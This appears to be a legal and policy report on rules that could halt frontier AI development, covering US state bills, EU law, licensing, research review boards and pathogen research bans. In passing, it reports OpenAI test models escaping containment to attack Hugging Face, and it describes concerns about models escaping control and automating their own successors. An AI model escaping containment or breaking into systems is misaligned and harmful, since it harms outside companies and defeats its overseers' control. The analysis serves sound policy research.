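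The exception for training and evaluation gave research limited protection because it covered only work on the model in question. The ban would have applied if a company used that model to write code for its successor. It is unclear whether a study of how the model represents grammar would have counted as "reasonable evaluation".

The bill let developers design their own tests but defined, in vague terms, what result was acceptable. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. That would have pushed laboratories towards common methods without any official prescribing them.

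Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether people would use a model in a high-risk setting. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He therefore did not reject every duty to stop, but the legislature left the ban out when it returned to the subject with SB 53.

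### What New York removed

New York went a step further by enacting its ban. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, called such obligations "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks, in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

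Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to change it, according to her memorandum, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendments removed the ban and the requirement for a yearly outside audit. They passed the Senate 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

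The amended act still regulates the decision to release a model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments, and whether its mitigations are adequate, when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A court could have found a release unlawful under the earlier text because the model was too dangerous, but the state must now show that the company broke its framework, misled people or failed in some other listed duty.

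This change spares judges from deciding how much catastrophic risk is reasonable. They have no precedents for that question, and experts disagree on it. But it also means New York can no longer use the act against a developer that honestly describes a reckless decision and then carries it out.

### The European test of "acceptable" risk

The broadest stopping rule now in use is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable" (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Because the rule covers development, it can halt a training run, unlike SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk.

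The company first sets the standard in its safety framework, which defines tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and explains how the company will decide whether the risk at each tier is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must take suitable measures, such as strengthening safeguards or withdrawing the model, and assess the risks again before it proceeds.

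The company sends its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, which may conclude that the criteria are too lax. The Commission can now demand corrective measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. So far the code lets laboratories adopt quite different criteria. If the AI Office started rejecting frameworks until they all contained the same limit, that limit would become the official definition of "acceptable", although each company would still publish it as its own.

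The consequences of refusing to sign the code are modest. Meta declined in July 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the stopping rule. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the AI Act's duties by other means. According to the Commission's guidelines, it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about its methods. It also loses possible credit for signing when the Commission sets a fine. In return, it avoids expressly promising to stop development. Companies seem to have enough of a choice for the code to be called voluntary, at least until the Commission punishes a non-signatory for lacking something that only the code requires.

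### Licensing as a prior restraint

A licence would go further than these rules, because a developer would need an official's permission. Mark and Scher analysed how American courts might treat licences for training models, releasing their weights or selling access to them.

If courts regard a model or its outputs as speech, a licence requirement is a *prior restraint*, a rule that blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts distrust such rules but allow some licensing systems with enough safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the system did not guarantee a prompt court decision and made exhibitors prove that their films deserved protection.

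Mark and Scher draw four requirements from these cases: clear standards for approval, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The last requirement conflicts with the kind of licensing they have in mind. They cite aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, where the applicant has to demonstrate safety. If an AI regulator had to prove danger before refusing a licence, it would have to approve models that were too poorly understood for anyone to prove them dangerous.

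Mark and Scher think the government would not need the four safeguards if a court decided that the licence controlled what models do, regardless of the content of speech. That description fits a test of whether a model can break out of a computer system better than it fits a test of the model's written answers about viruses.

Mark and Scher argue that a narrow rule about content could survive even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit training designated terrorist groups in peaceful methods of resolving disputes. The government did not have to show that the groups were about to attack the United States. The precedent helps a regulator worried about biological weapons more than one worried about a model escaping human control, which courts may find more speculative.

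### Secret research and the hydrogen bomb article

Congress could instead leave laboratories free to work but stop them from publishing. This would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lawyers have treated his phrase as the test ever since.

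The best precedent for classifying AI research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about making and using nuclear weapons "born secret", meaning it was classified from the moment someone produced it, even if that person was a private physicist with no government funding. In 1954 Congress relaxed the rules so that industry could develop nuclear power, but also extended the secrecy to weapon designs.

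A court has tested this power against the First Amendment only once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it, reasoning that people killed in a nuclear war cannot exercise free speech. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the decision does not bind anyone else.

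The government would find Stewart's test harder to meet for an AI paper. The judge in Wisconsin knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, could point to no demonstration of AI's destructive power. The attack on Hugging Face has since given the government better evidence, but no one died in it. The government would also have to connect the danger to the particular paper it wanted to suppress. A paper on making training slightly cheaper might speed up the development of dangerous models everywhere, but the harm would be neither direct nor immediate.

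History offers some support for secrecy. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues began withholding results that might help Germany build a bomb. One unpublished measurement indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured the same thing, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But Szilard and his colleagues chose this secrecy themselves. Their success also shows a drawback of secrecy, since the German error lasted because nobody published a correction. Errors in AI safety research would also last longer if outsiders could not read it.

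Enforcement would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. A person who learns a bomb's design still needs uranium or plutonium, whereas an ordinary company can try many ideas about AI on its own computers.

### Authority, speed and fair procedure

No federal agency can impose either scheme today, according to Mark and Scher. Under the *major questions doctrine*, which the Supreme Court applied to power station emissions in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes voluntary standards and cannot enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to require reports on large models, exists to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher think it is too weak a basis for restricting releases.

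An agency with authority could still be too slow. For a major rule, White House review of the draft can take 90 days, public comment another 60, and review of the final version 90 more. That adds up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule, and frontier companies may have replaced their best models by then. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. This would help the agency keep up, but public comment is also how outside scientists tell an agency that its test doesn't measure what the agency thinks it does, and such mistakes do more harm when the test is binding.

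Developers would also have procedural rights. Georgia used to suspend the driving licences of uninsured motorists after accidents unless they deposited money, without considering who might be at fault. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court required the state to hold a hearing on possible fault before suspending a licence. An AI company could probably demand notice and a hearing before it lost a licence, except in an emergency. Courts have long let officials seize rotten food, for example, before giving the owner a hearing.

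These rights apply only when a company has a legitimate claim to what it loses, and a developer that has spent $1 billion on a model has a stronger claim than one that has only sketched a model. Mark and Scher therefore advise regulators to set certification standards as early as "model ideation". This is a sensible way to avoid lawsuits, but it would involve the state while researchers are still deciding what to try.

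### The arguments over licensing

Advocates of approval requirements point out that some harms cannot be undone. Congress overhauled air safety after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and flying became safer. Mark and Scher argue that waiting for a disaster before regulating would fail for an AI system more capable than its makers, because there might be no second chance. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. Liability is also a weak deterrent if the damage would exceed what a company could pay. According to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

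Opponents doubt that licensing would work and fear that it would concentrate power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that training costs would keep falling, so people who ignored the rules could build powerful models anyway. They also argued that a few licensed companies would dominate, and that a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who depended on it. They preferred to strengthen the defences of likely targets. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, warned the same year that strict licensing would concentrate power in the companies and governments that controlled the models. He wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI instead of its development.

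The enforcement objection is strong against a permanent licensing system and weaker against a temporary one for the leading companies, which need enormous data centres that officials can find. The objection about concentration is harder to answer, because established companies can afford lawyers and test teams and could help write standards that suit their own methods.

From the standpoint of research, licensing is easier to justify at release or before extensive internal use than before training, because officials can then test a model directly for dangerous abilities. Before training, the lab and officials are arguing about forecasts, and officials have reason to refuse permission because they will be blamed more for mistakenly allowing a disaster than for mistakenly preventing a discovery.

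### Voluntary testing before release

The federal government has so far not required licences. President Donald Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves, although he has said he is open to more guardrails, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. A 2026 executive order provides for voluntary pre-release arrangements with frontier developers.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute could give the companies its findings but had no power to delay a launch.

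A president cannot create a licensing system by executive order alone, so an arrangement of this kind legally has to be voluntary unless Congress has authorised something stronger. But a company will also consider the government's other powers. Federal agencies buy AI systems, regulate exports of the chips that run them and investigate the companies that make them. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report mentioned in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A company facing such a demand may hesitate to refuse a request from another part of the government.

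Courts can treat a nominally voluntary request as coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" titles and thanked them in advance for cooperating. The commission had no power to ban a book, but police officers visited distributors afterwards, and the Supreme Court treated the scheme as censorship. A developer could use this precedent most easily if officials pressed it to suppress a paper or an opinion. To challenge pressure to delay a release, it would first have to show that releasing a model is speech. In practice, a scheme is voluntary if a developer can decline to take part, or release a model over an agency's objection, without losing a contract or permit it would otherwise have had.

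### Lawsuits to halt development

Private plaintiffs have asked an American court to impose a duty to stop. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco. They want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

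Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated rounds
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- putting advanced systems into use despite a risk of catastrophe
- putting into use systems that break into other people's computers
- putting into use systems that their developers may be unable to contain

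The plaintiffs connect these practices to existing law by citing California's policy of promoting safe frontier AI, its public nuisance law and its protections against unauthorised computer access. They also quote the companies, including the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". California law bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

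The nonprofits say they lost money or property, as the law requires, because they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the dangers. That argument has legal support, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy.

The remedy will be harder to obtain. The hacking claims concern events that have already happened, and a judge could order better containment without stopping all progress. The case for a general freeze depends mainly on predicted harm, and ordering one would require the court to do what California's elected officials have declined to do. The legislature passed a narrower ban in SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it, and SB 53 requires disclosure instead. California judges can refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex policy questions that belong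 to a legislature or an agency. The plaintiffs can answer that nuisance law has always applied to dangers that no statute mentions, and that SB 53 does not authorise companies to endanger the public.

The order would also be difficult to apply, because a new model might be better at chemistry but worse at programming than the last one, and someone would have to decide whether it was "more capable". Each defendant would be held at its present level, so the leader would keep its lead over the other four, while companies outside the suit could overtake all five. Of the four questions, the freeze bears most directly on the one about subject, since it would forbid the companies to build the systems that many of their researchers most want to study. The companies could still publish whatever they liked about their existing models.

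As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

Some states want narrower orders against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court in September to stop the company from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. In October eight other states sued over harm to ChatGPT users. They want the court to bar self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Nobody yet knows how to prove such alignment, so the condition might amount to a ban.

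Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The company might have paused anyway after the Hugging Face attack.

Companies that agree to pause AI development together could face legal risk. Bot Mutiny describes a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Companies that wanted to slow down together would therefore have a reason to prefer a government order to a private agreement.

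## Review boards and research bans in medicine and biology

Prior approval of AI research is still mostly a proposal, but American scientists who study people or genetically modified organisms have worked under it for about 50 years. Ethics boards began by reviewing dangerous medical experiments and later expanded to interviews and questionnaires, while the rules on genetic engineering loosened as scientists learned that most of the work was safe. More recently, the federal government stopped reviewing one class of pathogen experiments case by case and decided not to fund any of them.

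### How an ethics board works

From 1932, the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in hundreds of black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. It told them they were receiving free treatment and did not offer them penicillin when that became the standard cure. After newspapers exposed the study in 1972, the government turned its existing policies on prior review of research into regulations. It made committees inside universities and hospitals the main reviewers, which left academic medicine with considerable autonomy (Riley 2013).

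These committees are called institutional review boards, and most follow a federal regulation known as the Common Rule. Suppose a psychologist wants to test whether a night without sleep makes people worse at spotting lies. The psychologist sends the board a plan that covers whom the study will recruit, what participants will undergo, the risks, and how the team will obtain consent and protect the data. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve the study, refuse it or demand changes, such as letting participants sleep for a few hours. If it refuses, it must explain why in writing and let the researcher respond, but university officials cannot overrule the refusal.

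The board can approve a study only if the design is sound and avoids needless risk, and the remaining risk is reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It also checks consent, privacy and the fair selection of participants. This gives the board a lot of power over research methods. It also has some power over which topics are studied, because it judges how important the knowledge is. The rule does not let it decide which findings are acceptable.

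The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. Drug companies also need a review board's permission, because the Food and Drug Administration applies its own version of the rule to research for marketing approval, whoever pays for it, according to the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). Internet companies that experiment on their users usually don't need permission. In January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people to learn whether other people's emotions affected what these users wrote. As a private company, it did not need a board's permission.

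*Constitutional Analysis of Research Ethics Review Laws* (Chen, 2015) lists New York, Virginia and Maryland as US states that require review of much private research on people. New York can impose a civil penalty of up to $2,000 for a violation, and Virginia treats one as a misdemeanour. In Denmark, a researcher who skips a required review can go to prison for up to four months.

### The rule on long-range effects

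One provision of the Common Rule is meant to keep review boards from judging the purpose of research. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board should not count among a study's risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. For example, a board reviewing a study of whether welfare payments discourage work may ask whether the interviews will embarrass anyone, but it should not refuse the study because a politician might use the results to cut the payments.

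The rule limits which harms a reviewer may consider, but not the reviewer's power over method. A board can still protect bystanders, and HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* observes that boards commonly consider risks to people outside a study, although the regulations contain little about them. For example, a board may consider the risk that a volunteer who takes a live vaccine will infect a relative, because the experiment itself would cause that harm. The rule excludes harm caused by the knowledge the research produces, such as someone misusing the published results years later.

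In practice this protection is fairly weak. As Chen points out, the Common Rule sets criteria for boards to apply but does not confine them to those criteria, and words such as "reasonable" allow very different judgments. A board that dislikes a study's likely conclusion can object to its sample size instead. Institutions also misstate the rule. In a passage of *Assessing Reasonableness of Risks in Relation to Benefits*, the University of Nevada, Reno tells reviewers not to count long-range effects as benefits, whereas the federal text excludes them from the risks a board should consider. A reviewer who relied on that passage alone might undervalue basic research and would not learn that boards should not count its possible misuse as a risk.

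### Is board approval a licence to speak?

The legal scholar Philip Hamburger argues in *The New Censorship* (2004) that the whole review board system is unconstitutional. He starts from seventeenth-century England, where printers needed a licence before they could publish a book. On his reading, the First Amendment was meant above all to rule out such licensing, however good the licensor's reasons. The Common Rule applies to a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge, so the intention to learn something and tell others triggers it. A professor may need a board's approval to ask a stranger about politics for a study, while a journalist can ask the same question without permission.

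Hamburger also thinks it makes no difference that the government mostly works through conditions on funding. Universities promise to set up boards in return for federal money, and the boards control what professors and students may do. He calls this a new, soft kind of censorship that is harder to notice because it relies on cooperation and has a moral aim.

One reply is that nobody has a right to federal money without promising to protect the people in the experiment. Hamburger answers that choosing which projects to fund is different from requiring permission for research at institutions across the country. His answer has some force, because many universities chose to apply federal rules to all their research on people, even when the government did not fund it.

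The law professor James Weinstein offered a second reply, arguing that the Common Rule is aimed at what researchers do to people and affects speech only incidentally. Hamburger (2007), in *Two-Dimensional Doctrine and Three-Dimensional Law*, acknowledged that Weinstein had tested the rules against Supreme Court doctrine and reached "largely the opposite conclusion". Weinstein's argument is convincing for a drug trial but less so for an interview, where the researcher only talks. The current rule leaves fewer hard cases because it exempts many surveys and low-risk experiments, such as having people play an online game, and excludes journalism and oral history altogether.

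Chen takes a position between the two, based on court rulings about parade permits. In *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld a permit system because officials could consider only the time, place and manner of a march. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), it rejected a system that let officials decide which views people could express in the street. Chen concludes that prior review of research is lawful if the law limits reviewers to protecting participants, but that the Common Rule gives boards too much discretion to meet this standard. A narrower rule could apply to all research on people, whoever funded it. This seems the best of the three positions, though courts have so far left the Common Rule in place.

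### What prior review costs

The most detailed evidence on delay and inconsistency comes from studies that needed approval from many boards. Lee Green and colleagues described one in *Health Services Research* in 2006. They wanted to observe medical practice at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using the same plan at each. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took a median of 286 days, and the team spent about 4,680 hours on the process over 19 months, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

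Required procedures can bias a study's findings even when nobody tells the researchers what to conclude. A Canadian registry of stroke patients had to obtain consent from each patient or a relative before it could use their full records. In its second phase, it enrolled only about half of the eligible patients. Of those enrolled, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those not enrolled, because nurses often could not get consent from people who were dying. Data from the enrolled patients alone would have made strokes look much less deadly than they were.

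In another case, more than 100 intensive care units, most of them in Michigan, adopted a short checklist for inserting catheters, with steps such as washing hands. Bloodstream infections fell by up to two-thirds. In 2007 federal officials decided that the project was research on people and should have had fuller review and consent, and the hospitals stopped collecting data until the officials changed course in early 2008. Hospitals had always been free to use the checklist, but they needed permission to study whether it worked.

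These examples are among the worst, and they show only the drawbacks of review boards. *The Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards* (Hyman, 2007) asks whether boards are the "least worst" way to promote research ethics. The evidence does not settle this, because nobody has a comparable count of the injuries that boards have prevented. Chen defends boards by arguing that anyone who sits on one long enough will meet researchers with too little respect for their participants. A more selective system might keep most of the benefit. For example, *Institutional Review Boards, Regulatory Incentives, and Some Modest Proposals for Reform* (Carpenter, 2006) suggests letting social scientists decide whether their own work is exempt, and disciplining them afterwards if it causes harm.

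### Recombinant DNA and the rules that loosened

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The technique, recombinant DNA, was about two years old, and nobody knew whether a modified microbe could escape and spread disease. The request was not legally binding, but researchers generally followed it.

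About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this agreement in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, required weakened bacteria for some experiments, and prohibited several classes of experiment. The guidelines were binding on institutions that took NIH money. Congress considered several bills to extend them to industry but passed none, and companies mostly followed them voluntarily.

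The guidelines strongly affected how scientists worked. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria. The rules required the highest level of containment for human DNA of this kind, so the team flew to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, where contamination ruined the experiment. Scientists working with Genentech built the gene from chemicals instead. The guidelines barely restricted synthetic DNA, and the Genentech group got bacteria to produce human insulin that year. The rules had helped determine which method succeeded, though not the subject of the research or its result.

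NIH also paid for experiments to find out whether the fears were justified. Under the strictest containment, its scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and tested whether the bacteria could infect mice. The modified bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from late 1978. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed only ordinary precautions, and those that had been prohibited outright needed specific approval instead. Germany chose legislation instead of guidelines, and its constitutional court upheld the disputed duties in 2010.

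The American guidelines could change quickly because an agency had written them and could amend them without Congress, which also lets the agency expand them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes to replace the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards while removing "red tape for low-risk research". A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that the new policy would also cover natural microbes that cause human disease and would require each institution to have a written assurance approved every four years. Compliance would remain a condition of funding.

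### When review of pathogen research became a ban

*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism new or stronger abilities. This research became controversial in 2011, when two teams altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, whose response to flu resembles ours. Supporters said such work could help prevent pandemics by identifying dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that an accident with the altered viruses could start one.

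The US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014. In 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review, in which experts considered whether a project's likely benefits justified its risks. A broader review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to write a stricter policy. NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

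The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for research that is intended to achieve, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if significant harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts, and re-creating an extinct agent. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director described this as the first explicit prohibition of such research.

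Wain-Hobson (2026), who supports the ban, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven categories come from the 2004 Fink Report. That report, by a committee of the US National Academies, listed them as experiments that should have expert review before anyone carried them out. The 2026 policy uses much the same list to decide what the government will not fund. Scientists proposing such work could once try to persuade reviewers that its benefits outweighed its risks. Now an independent body reviews only proposals that might fall under the ban, to make sure that they do not. The safety plan for such a proposal is expressly "not a plan on how to allow" the banned work.

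The policy keeps some of the old balancing of benefits against harms, but moves it into the decision about whether an experiment belongs to the class. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against its potential harm to society, which is part of the definition. This makes it hard to predict which experiments will be included. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict, Huxiu reports, while the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall sees it as an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for what counts.

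Tuberculosis shows the difficulty. It spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But researchers often study how the bacterium becomes resistant to drugs, and conferring resistance is one of the seven outcomes.

The policy also applies when an experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition. The researcher must then stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such a result may lose current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Scientists therefore have good reason to avoid experiments near the boundary, including some that would probably have been allowed.

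The U.S. Government policy requires pathogen reviewers to consider what readers might do with a result, whereas ethics boards should ignore this under the Common Rule. Researchers covered by the policy must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks, and harm to society can include an information hazard, meaning knowledge that is dangerous in itself. Both rules make sense for the typical case, because a reader can do little direct damage with a welfare survey but much more with a recipe for a more contagious virus.

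The policy gave agencies two conflicting deadlines for publishing guidance, 17 November 2026 (120 days) in one part and 16 January 2027 (180 days) in another. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both the guidance and the new review system exist.

### What carries over to AI laboratories

Most of these rules depend on public money, and frontier laboratories rely mainly on private money. Under the pathogen policy, a university that takes federal money for life sciences must report privately funded experiments in the dangerous categories. An institution that takes none may harm its chances of future funding if it ignores the policy. But the government concedes that it needs new legislation to stop the research everywhere. A working group will look at further measures, including for private research (Jones Day, 2026).

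A legislature could impose prior review on AI companies directly, as New York did for private research on people. The law would then lack one of the main defences of the Common Rule, that a researcher who objects can turn down federal funding. It would have to be defended as a regulation of conduct, and after the parade cases, courts would be more likely to uphold it if it specified exactly what reviewers could consider.

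The long-range-effects rule could help with that, but an AI law could not simply copy it, because ethics boards mainly protect study participants, while the frontier safety laws address harm to strangers. A suitable version would let reviewers consider the direct effects an experiment might have, such as a break-in to another company's computers, but not what people might later do with the published findings. It would have covered the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but not a paper on cheaper training. A model's weights are harder to classify because they are both the result of an experiment and a tool that a thief can use the same day.

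A list of banned outcomes would fit AI less well than biology. A virologist who changes a gene to make a virus more transmissible usually knows which property the experiment is about. A developer that trains a larger general-purpose model expects it to improve at hundreds of things, and may discover only afterwards that one of them is finding software vulnerabilities. A law banning any training run with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous ability could cover nearly every frontier model. It could also stop useful safety work, since researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave on purpose to learn how to detect such behavior. The pathogen policy does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to monitor the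 use of AI in biology rather than bar funding for it.

The recombinant DNA guidelines are the more encouraging precedent for AI, because they included a way to discover that they were too strict. But NIH could test one weakened strain of bacteria and rely on the result for years. A test that clears today's AI model is much weaker evidence that the next one is safe, so a regulator would have to keep gathering new evidence before it could safely relax a rule.

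## Research exemptions and models used inside the company

Product-safety laws often exempt research, partly because an experiment that stays in a laboratory can harm few people outside it. That reason does not apply when an experiment escapes the laboratory, as in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act has two research exemptions, and the European Commission is now working out how far they protect a company whose model escapes during a test. California's SB 53 instead regulates *internal use*, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, even if the developer never releases it.

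### What companies do with unreleased models

Internal use begins when employees start using a model, which may be long before customers can. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. A company can also choose never to release a model and use it only internally.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal models differ from public ones. Researchers often use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, because it is more useful to them. The company may also let the model read private code, run programs on its servers, start training runs and direct other AI systems. A released model leads to user reports, press coverage and outside research, but regulators and other outsiders learn about an internal model only what the company chooses to disclose.

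The internal use that worries people most is *automated AI research*, in which models help build better models by designing experiments, writing code and analysing results. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, for example, runs on Gemini models and has made training them more efficient.

Anthropic has published the clearest figures for 2026. In an October securities filing, it reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads may be more informative. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

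The main concern about this trend, as Pistillo summarises it, is that if AI systems do more and more of the work on their successors, capabilities could grow explosively and people could lose the ability to understand, audit or control the result. This could happen before a company releases anything, so a law that applies only from release would not cover it. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act mentions the risk of models "training other models", and the voluntary Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But neither document settles whether the Act applies to a model that never leaves the company.

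### What the AI Act exempts

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system combines one or more models with other software, such as tools and a user interface. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to a company that places either a general-purpose model or a system on the EU market. It also applies to a company that puts a system "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. The article does not mention putting a model into service, and much of the dispute is about that omission.

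Four other provisions matter:

- **Article 2(6)** exempts a model or system that a company has "specifically developed" for scientific research and uses for nothing else. A company that trains a model to sell and also lends it to its scientists would not qualify.
- **Article 2(8)** exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. This covers commercial research too, but only for a time.
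- **Recital 97** explains when duties for general-purpose models begin. Normally this is when the company places the model on the market. If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.
- **Article 55** requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may come from developing, selling or using them, and to report serious incidents.

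Recital 97 also states that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The recital does not specify which obligations are relevant to a model that only employees use.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out. The Act defines such testing as a temporary test of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. That describes a planned field trial, such as letting a hospital try a diagnostic tool for a month. In the Hugging Face case, the models ended up on a real company's computers, but OpenAI intended to run its test in a closed environment, so it could argue that it never carried out a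 real-world test.

### The argument that the Act covers internal models

Pistillo, of Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers most internal use. An American developer that gives employees in its Paris office a coding agent it doesn't sell has put the system into service, because it has supplied the system for its own use in the EU. If the agent runs only in California but the developer sends its output to Paris, the Act may still apply, because Article 2(1)(c) covers systems whose output people use in the EU.

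This argument works directly for systems, but Article 55 applies to models, so Pistillo uses Recital 97 to extend the argument to them. A model can do little until the company connects it to tools, data and other software, which makes it part of a system. Once employees start using that system, the model counts as being on the market under the recital. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends then, since it covers only what happens beforehand.

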